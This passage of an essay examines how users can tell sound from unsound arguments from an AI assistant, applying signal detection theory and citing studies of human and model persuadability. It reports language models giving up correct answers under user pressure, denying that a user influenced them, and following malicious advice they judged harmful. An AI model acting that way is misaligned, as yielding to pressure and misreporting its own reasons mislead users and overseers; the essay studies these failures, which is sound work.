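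Suppose the user confirms that the fund pays two percentage points more than her account. She thinks she would find a gap this large in 80% of the cases where moving is right and 40% of those where it is wrong. The gap should then raise her belief that moving is right from 0.3 to 0.46, even if she gives no weight to the assistant's eloquence. If she still says that the assistant could make anything sound good, she is ignoring evidence that no longer depends on the assistant.

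### Proofs and calculations

The assistant's four reasons require different degrees of trust in it. The claim that the user would have $10,450 more after ten years requires none, because she can work out 40,000 × 1.04¹⁰ − 40,000 × 1.02¹⁰ on a calculator. If the answer matches, she should accept the claim even from a known liar.

When she checks the calculation, she also finds that it is correct only if both rates stay the same for ten years, but the assistant's next reason is that rates will fall. She missed this conflict when she considered the case as a whole. She has found a better objection than her general remark about clever systems by examining one claim at a time.

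People can be wrong about a proof even when they have read every line. Let *a* and *b* be the same nonzero number. Then *a*² = *ab*, and subtracting *b*² from both sides gives *a*² − *b*² = *ab* − *b*². Factoring gives (*a* + *b*)(*a* − *b*) = *b*(*a* − *b*). Cancelling (*a* − *b*) leaves *a* + *b* = *b*, so 2*b* = *b*, and therefore 2 = 1. The mistake is cancelling (*a* − *b*), which divides by zero because *a* = *b*.

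Someone who can't find the mistake in a proof that 2 = 1 can still reject it, because she is certain that 2 is not 1. She can't do this if the theorem is new to her and she doesn't already know whether it is true. Fantl gives the example of a student who has just learned some advanced rules of inference. A proof that uses them should convince her less than it would convince someone familiar with them, and she may know the theorem mainly because her professor says it is true. Similarly, a user who can't follow a chatbot's proof has only the chatbot's word for it. She could reasonably wait to accept the theorem until a mathematician or a proof-checking program had confirmed the proof.

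### Factual claims with sources

The user can check the fund's yield in a minute by opening the page the assistant linked to and confirming that the page is the fund's own. Until she does, she may reasonably decline to believe the figure, especially if the assistant has given her false figures before. But declining to check does not count as weighing the argument, and with $40,000 at stake, it is hard to justify rejecting the claim without taking that minute to look.

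Once she has confirmed the yield, her remaining worry should be what the assistant left out. In this case, it didn't mention that a bond fund, unlike a savings account, loses value when interest rates rise. If a one-point rise in rates cut the fund's price by 6%, she would lose $2,400, or three years of the extra interest.

She can discover this without distrusting the assistant, by looking up the risks of bond funds or asking a savings adviser. If she then decides that she can't afford such a loss, she has a reason not to move the money, which she can explain and someone else can examine.

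### Forecasts

Her reply is strongest against the prediction that interest rates will fall. She can't check it today, and she probably knows too little economics to judge the reasoning behind it. A fluent explanation of why rates will rise might convince her just as easily.

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence, and he explains how a novice can use them without becoming an expert. Few people could work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. If someone repeatedly makes claims that others can confirm only later, and the claims turn out to be true, a novice can infer that this person has some special knowledge.

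The user can apply the same test to interest rates, but she needs predictions that the assistant made before the outcome was known, and enough of them to rule out luck. If she asks it to forecast last year's rates, it may do well only because its training text included the answer. She may find a record of past predictions more easily for professional forecasters, and if they do little better than chance, she should give the assistant's prediction little weight as well.

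If she can find no record, she is right to stay close to 0.3 on this part of the case. But this doesn't show that her savings account is the better choice. She would do worse by staying if rates fell sharply, so whether to leave the money where it is also depends on what happens to rates.

### Moral arguments

The claim that she shouldn't keep her money in a bank that finances coal mines combines several others. She can check the factual one, that the bank lends to coal mines. She must then decide whether it is wrong to help finance serious harm, and whether someone with a savings account is doing so.

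No later event will settle those two questions, so an assistant can't earn a track record on them as a forecaster can. But she may need less help with them. If she already refuses to buy shares in coal companies for this reason, the assistant only has to point out the connection, much as Barbara reminded Andy of Steve's visits to New York. The assistant's skill in arguing then doesn't justify ignoring the point. She might still make the relevant reply that a saver has much less influence than a shareholder.

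She has more reason for suspicion if the principle is new to her and she accepts it only because each step seemed to follow from the last. Alexander imagines an intelligent engineer who has never been misled by a clever argument and becomes a terrorist after hearing a good argument for terrorism. He would be safer if he thought that people can prove anything with arguments. When a conclusion would require her to do serious harm, her confidence that the harm is wrong can justify rejecting the conclusion before she finds the flaw in the argument, just as she can reject a proof that 2 = 1. Moving her savings to another bank would not seriously harm anyone, and she could move them back, so she can reasonably do it on the strength of a less certain argument.

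Moral questions are also where a general distrust of arguments most easily protects prejudice. Fantl considers whether people may dismiss a moral argument because similar ones have misled people before. The legal scholar Josephine Ross, for example, notes that opponents of same-sex marriage appealed to the welfare of children, as opponents of interracial marriage had done. Fantl would like some version of this reasoning to work, but observes that opponents of abortion also use it when they compare the claim that a fetus isn't human with old defences of slavery.

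Upbringing also affects what sounds suspicious. Alexander points out that in some circles it sounds strange to say that astrology doesn't work. A user who rejects every moral argument with a surprising conclusion will keep the moral views she grew up with, whether they are good or bad. After the assistant criticises her bank, she could ask it to defend the bank just as skilfully. If she accepts the defence without suspicion, she did not reject the criticism because of the assistant's skill.

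## Three users who doubt an assistant: telling vigilance from a failure to respond to reasons

Suppose the assistant warns three drivers, Anna, Ben and Clara, about snow on Friday and advises them to leave on Saturday. All three reply, "I don't trust you on this", and keep their plans.

Anna usually accepts the assistant's strong arguments and rejects its weak ones. This time it gave no source for the forecast, and last month it told her that a closed road was open. Ben rejects almost everything an AI tells him. Clara mostly judges arguments by whether she likes their conclusions, and she wants to leave on Friday.

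An observer who hears only the refusal can't tell which of the three users is speaking. Suppose Anna accepts 60% of sound arguments and 10% of unsound ones, while Ben accepts 10% of both. If the argument about snow is unsound, each would refuse it 90% of the time, so a refusal doesn't help the observer tell them apart. If it is sound, Anna would refuse it 40% of the time and Ben 90%. An observer who initially thought Anna and Ben equally likely should then become only 69% sure that the speaker is Ben. Clara accepts 10% of unwelcome arguments, sound or not, so on this subject she refuses as often as Ben.

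Kubsch argues that trust should fit the evidence a listener holds. If so, Anna was right to doubt an unsourced forecast even if it snows on Friday. If it doesn't snow, Ben's doubt will have been correct only by luck.

### What would change their minds

Someone who refuses is responding to reasons only if different reasons would have changed their answer. Fischer and Ravizza's imaginary interviewer could test this by changing one feature of the case at a time.

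| Change to the case | Anna | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant gives a better argument, with two independent forecasts of heavy snow | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |
| The assistant has been right about this road all winter | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |
| A friend who knows the road makes the same argument | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |
| The listener has confirmed the forecast on the weather service's page | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |
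| The assistant gives an equally weak argument for leaving on Friday | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |

If a better argument would change a listener's mind, the refusal was at least partly a response to the original argument's weakness. If no argument would, the listener is not receptive to reasons of this kind. The interviewer should try some very strong arguments before concluding that none would work, because someone with a lot to lose may reasonably require a lot of evidence.

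A good record should make a listener more willing to accept the forecast on the assistant's word, but only if she knows about the record. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students answer questions about science, logic and probability and then discuss five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group.

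In one experiment, students learned the right answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, the model that had always been right persuaded them 95% of the time, and the model that had always been wrong persuaded them 61% of the time. In a second experiment, the students never learned the right answers, and the figures were 90% and 89%. So a user can sincerely say that a bad record would make her doubt an assistant and still believe one that is always wrong.

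Responses to the friend's argument are harder to interpret. Anna may accept it because a friend who knows the road is a more reliable source. Ben's response is more informative when the interviewer combines it with the next test. He accepts the forecast from a friend but refuses it from the assistant even after confirming it himself, so his objection can't be that the assistant might have got the forecast wrong.

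A milder version of Ben would accept the argument once he had confirmed the forecast. His rule would be never to take an AI's word for anything, though he could still use AI to find things worth checking. Checking would take time, and he would miss some good advice that he couldn't check, but he would still be responding to reasons.

When a listener says she doubts the premises, the most informative test is to confirm them. If she still refuses, she needs another objection, perhaps that the assistant left something out or that snow wouldn't make the drive dangerous. Clara can probably find one, but the interviewer can answer that one too. If she raises a new objection each time, it becomes likely that none of them was the reason for her refusal.

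Clara's pattern is clearest when the conclusion changes but the quality of the argument doesn't. She may not notice it herself, because her feeling of being manipulated could be sincere even if it arises only when the assistant disagrees with her. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people discussed with a human or an AI how much to donate to charity. They rated more sycophantic advisers as less manipulative. This is only a correlation, but flattery should, if anything, make people more suspicious.

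### Recognising bad advice and following it anyway

The interviewer's questions are hypothetical, and people may be wrong about what they would do. They may also recognise a reason without acting on it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance on AI as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act accordingly. The first part of this definition corresponds closely to receptivity, and the second to reactivity.

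The students who received no feedback may have had the first ability without the second. Afterwards, those whose assistant had always been wrong in the first four conversations rated how often it said incorrect things at 4.0 out of 7, compared with 3.0 among those whose assistant had always been right. Both groups followed the assistant equally often. Jones and colleagues suggest that students were dimly aware of its unreliability, but not enough to change their behaviour. They also mention that students may have based the ratings on how often they had agreed with the assistant. In that case the ratings wouldn't show that anyone had noticed the errors at the time.

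Robinson and colleagues found a clearer gap in language models, which could evaluate advice when asked but often didn't use that evaluation when they acted. The models carried out tasks such as choosing the best deal among online listings while another model advised them, and malicious advice lowered their success rate by about 41 percentage points on average. But when the researchers asked them to estimate the value of following the advice, their average estimate was positive for good advice and negative for malicious advice.

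A user's words are therefore incomplete evidence of whether she relies on an assistant's advice. Someone who says "I don't trust you on this" may quietly change her plans anyway, and someone who says she always checks AI advice may follow it without checking.

### Doubts that a user cannot explain

Suppose on another occasion the assistant tells Anna that the pass will be free of ice because the valley will stay above freezing. She has driven the road for twenty years. The argument seems wrong to her, but she can't say why.

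The interviewer could still find out whether she is responding to a reason. If her doubt disappears when the assistant cites the temperature at the top of the pass, and returns when it cites the valley temperature again, she has recognised that the valley temperature doesn't support the conclusion, even though she couldn't have put this into words.

Richter's spelling experiment suggested that people check claims automatically. Kubsch distinguishes this check from the disposition to heed it when an answer sounds fluent and confident. On his account, a user could be vigilant by looking into a vague sense of conflict before she knows what caused it.

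So responding to reasons doesn't require being able to state them. But a doubt that nobody can state is harder to correct. Ben might also say that something seems wrong, but he would feel that way whatever the assistant wrote. Anna can't rule out by introspection that her doubt is like his. If her decision affects other people, they can reasonably ask for more than a feeling. She could respond by varying the argument until she finds a version that removes her doubt.

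### Discrimination and the acceptance threshold

Psychologists can measure the difference between these listeners with signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgements made under uncertainty. Let *H* be the share of sound arguments that a listener accepts, and *F* the share of unsound arguments that she accepts. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

The function z turns a share into a position on a normal distribution, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(10%) is −1.28. The theory assumes that arguments vary in how convincing they seem to the listener, that sound arguments seem more convincing on average, and that she accepts any argument that seems convincing enough. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the averages for sound and unsound arguments. The acceptance threshold, c, is how convincing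 an argument has to seem before she accepts it, measured from the midpoint between those averages. A positive c means she is generally hard to persuade.

| Listener | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara, when she likes the conclusion | 90% | 90% | 0 | −1.28 |
| Ben, or Clara when she dislikes the conclusion | 10% | 10% | 0 | 1.28 |
| Anna | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |

Ben rejects as many unsound arguments as Anna does, and Clara accepts more of the sound ones when she likes the conclusion. Neither fact shows any skill, because Ben and Clara both treat sound and unsound arguments alike.

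The measure can miss Clara's bias if the experimenter ignores what she wants to believe. If she likes the conclusions of half the sound arguments and half the unsound ones, she accepts 50% of each. Her d′ and c are then both 0, so she appears to be guessing. If she instead likes the conclusions of 80% of the sound arguments and 20% of the unsound ones, she accepts 74% of the sound arguments and 26% of the unsound ones. Her d′ is then 1.29, almost as high as Anna's, though she still pays no attention to the arguments.

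### When a high threshold is right

A high threshold is not a fault in itself. Suppose Anna hears 100 sound arguments and 100 unsound ones. Her ability to tell them apart is fixed, but she can choose how convincing an argument must be before she accepts it. The table shows the total harm from her mistakes, with 1 unit for each sound argument she rejects and either 1 or 10 units for each unsound one she accepts.

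| Anna's policy | Sound accepted | Unsound accepted | Harm if accepting costs 1 | Harm if accepting costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral threshold (c = 0) | 78% | 22% | 44 | 242 |
| Her usual threshold (c = 0.51) | 60% | 10% | 50 | 140 |
| High threshold (c = 1.50) | 23% | 1% | 78 | 87 |
| Accept nothing | 0% | 0% | 100 | 100 |

If accepting an unsound argument is ten times as harmful as rejecting a sound one, Anna should reject more than three quarters of the sound arguments she hears. Her usual threshold would then do more harm than rejecting every argument. In general, if sound and unsound arguments are equally common and accepting an unsound one is *k* times as harmful, her best threshold is ln(*k*)/d′.

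This gives Ben a partial defence. If someone can't tell sound arguments from unsound ones, and half of them are unsound, they do best to reject them all when accepting an unsound argument is worse than rejecting a sound one. But if nine out of ten are sound, they do better to accept them all unless accepting an unsound one is more than nine times as harmful as rejecting a sound one. The right policy therefore depends on how reliable the assistant is and what is at stake. Ben considers neither, and would refuse a pancake recipe as firmly as a suggestion to change his medication.

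### Language models as listeners

In the October 2026 preprint *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues used this measure with seven language models as the listeners. They chose questions on subjects such as law, health and science that the model answered consistently, and a scripted user then disputed its answers. The user pressed for a wrong answer when the model was right and, with messages of the same form, for the right answer when it was wrong. *H* is therefore the share of conversations in which the model corrected a wrong answer, and *F* the share in which it abandoned a right one.

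These are the results when the user claimed expertise, for example by saying "I'm a licensed professional in this field":

| Model | Corrected a wrong answer (H) | Abandoned a right answer (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 60.8% | 6.7% | 1.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 55.5% | 5.3% | 1.72 | 0.73 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 87.6% | 62.0% | 0.84 | −0.72 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 87.8% | 66.0% | 0.75 | −0.78 |
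| Ministral 3 14B | 90.2% | 74.7% | 0.62 | −0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92.0% | 82.0% | 0.48 | −1.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.6% | 97.3% | not reliable | not reliable |

A test that counted only accepted corrections would rank Llama first, even though it changed its answer for nearly everyone who disagreed. OpenAI's two GPT-6 models responded much as Anna does, missing many corrections but rarely abandoning a right answer.

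Five of the seven models gave in more often when the user cited a textbook than when the user simply disagreed, even though the user never explained what the book said. The citation also made four of them worse at telling users who were right from users who were wrong. DeepSeek abandoned correct answers in 55% of conversations when the user simply disagreed, and in 97% when the user cited a textbook that the researchers had invented.

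To make models more vigilant, the researchers also told them to treat claims of expertise only as a reason to recheck their answer, and to change it only if an argument or fact held up. When the user claimed expertise, GPT-6 Luna then abandoned right answers in 0.7% of conversations, down from 6.7%, but it also corrected wrong answers in only 31.9%, down from 60.8%. The instruction mostly made it less willing to change its answer, whether right or wrong. Of the three models that received the instruction, only Llama got better at telling when to change its answer, and part of that gain may have come from no longer giving way to almost everyone.

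These results are weaker evidence of how models judge arguments than the measure might suggest, because the users' messages contained no arguments. A model could determine whether the user was right only by working through the question again. The right and wrong answers were also to different questions, and the model may have been less confident in its wrong answers. When the user only asked it to double-check, Ministral 3 8B changed 33% of its wrong answers and 4% of its right ones, so some of the measured discrimination occurs even when the user doesn't challenge the answer.

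Basta and colleagues also asked the models whether the user's message had changed their answer. When Ministral 3 8B had given up a correct answer to a user who gave no reasons, it denied about 30% of the time that the user had influenced it, although nothing else had prompted it to reconsider. Human coders agreed only moderately on how to classify such explanations. Still, listeners can misdescribe what changed their minds, as well as fail to state a reason they had.

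In a second study, the models worked as customer-support agents and were allowed to change a customer's email address only after the system had verified the customer. Llama never changed an address without verification, however hard the user pressed, so a model that yields to pressure in conversation won't necessarily yield in its actions.

### Measuring people in the same way

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a human version. It combines ten datasets of over 41,000 decisions, in which 1,229 people judged things such as skin lesions, news headlines and possible deepfake videos. When people's own judgement differed from the AI's, they adopted its advice in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of the cases where it was wrong. These averages imply a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, so people were reluctant to adopt the advice and not very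 good at telling whether it was right.

That caution made people less accurate. In every 100 cases, the AI correctly disagreed with people in about 21 and wrongly disagreed in about 13. People ended up with the right answer in about 52% of these disagreements, and would have been right in 62% if they had always followed the AI. These figures are averages across very different tasks. In a study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%, so they should have followed it much more often. In a study of news headlines, the AI was right only 52% of the time, so being hard to persuade made more sense.

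The students who talked to GPT-4.5 were much easier to persuade. In the first conversation where it disagreed with them, before they knew anything about its record, they accepted 84% of its right answers and 57% of its wrong ones. That implies a d′ of 0.82 and a c of −0.59. These were questions they felt sure about. On the questions they were least sure about, they were no more likely to accept right answers than wrong ones.

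Conversation may explain part of the contrast with Berger's datasets, where the AI often gave only a verdict. In a third experiment, Jones and colleagues had the AI argue against an answer that students had confidently got right. A conversation changed their answer 42% of the time, compared with 17% for a one-line message stating the wrong answer.

A threshold may depend on the software as well as the user. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. People who saw an AI's recommendation needed less evidence to say the theme was present than people without AI, but were no better at telling whether it was. Those who knew more about such puzzles discriminated better, but their thresholds were no different. Here d′ and c describe judgements about the puzzle rather than the AI's advice, but the result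 suggests that knowing a subject doesn't stop a recommendation from changing how much evidence people ask for.

None of these studies could identify Anna, Ben or Clara, because they mostly report averages over many people. A group made up equally of Annas and Bens would accept 35% of sound arguments and 10% of unsound ones, and would look like a group of moderately discriminating people. A better experiment would need several things:

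- *Many arguments per person.* With ten sound and ten unsound arguments, the margin of error on Anna's d′ would be about 1.3 either way, nearly as large as d′ itself. With 40 of each, it would be about 0.7.
- *Sound and unsound arguments for the same conclusions.* Otherwise a listener could do well just by knowing which conclusions are true.
- *Both welcome and unwelcome conclusions*, with separate results for each, to detect listeners like Clara.
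- *The same arguments from an AI and from a person*, to detect listeners like Ben.
- *Time to check the premises, and a real decision at the end*, so that the experiment measures what people do as well as what they say.

Even then, a low d′ would not always be a failing. If a student has no way to judge arguments about quantum chemistry, her inability to tell sound ones from unsound ones shows only that she lacks the knowledge. The experimenter would need to know what evidence participants had and whether they used it.

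### Who decides which arguments are sound?

To calculate *H* and *F*, someone must first sort the arguments into sound and unsound. Sorting is fairly easy for questions with known answers, but mistakes still happen. In the study of language models, a formatting problem led the researchers to treat some right answers as wrong, and they had to exclude 1,078 conversations. If whoever sorts the arguments puts 10% of them in the wrong group, Anna would seem to accept 55% of sound arguments and 15% of unsound ones, and her d′ would fall from 1.53 to 1.16.

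Random mistakes in sorting the arguments make everyone seem less able to tell sound ones from unsound ones. Biased sorting is worse because it raises the scores of people who share the bias. If the sorters tend to call an argument sound when they like its conclusion, and Clara likes the same conclusions, she will seem to judge arguments well. On political and moral questions, a high score might reflect little more than agreement with whoever designed the test.

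Experimenters can avoid some of this by planting the flaws themselves. They could take an argument that people on both sides consider reasonable and make a copy in which one figure is false or one step doesn't follow. They would then know which version was worse without deciding whether the conclusion was true. They could also give people matching arguments for opposite conclusions and check whether those people apply the same standard to both. But someone still has to judge whether the arguments match, and neither method can establish whether a moral premise is true.

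The problem is most serious when the assistant judges the user's doubt. Suppose it tells Anna that she rejected its forecast because she wanted to leave on Friday. The same charge may be true of Clara, but it assumes that the assistant's argument was good, which is the point in dispute. It also pressures Anna to give way to prove that she is open-minded.

An honest assistant would have the same difficulty. Suppose 80% of its arguments are sound, and a perfect listener accepts exactly those. The assistant thought all of its arguments were sound when it made them, so by its own count she has rejected one sound argument in five. It can't calculate *F* because it has no list of the unsound arguments it made. To make one, it would need outside evidence, such as reports of what the road was actually like.

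The counterfactual questions are therefore safer coming from the user herself or from a third party with no stake in the answer. The assistant could make them easier to answer by linking to the forecast, pointing out which claims she would have to take on its word, and offering the best case for leaving on Friday.

In an experiment reported in *Confirmation bias* (2025), people who saw a language model's arguments for each of two possible answers moved less towards the answer the model favoured than people who didn't see them. They were also more accurate when the model was wrong. But they may only have become harder to persuade, unless they followed the model as often as the others did when it was right.
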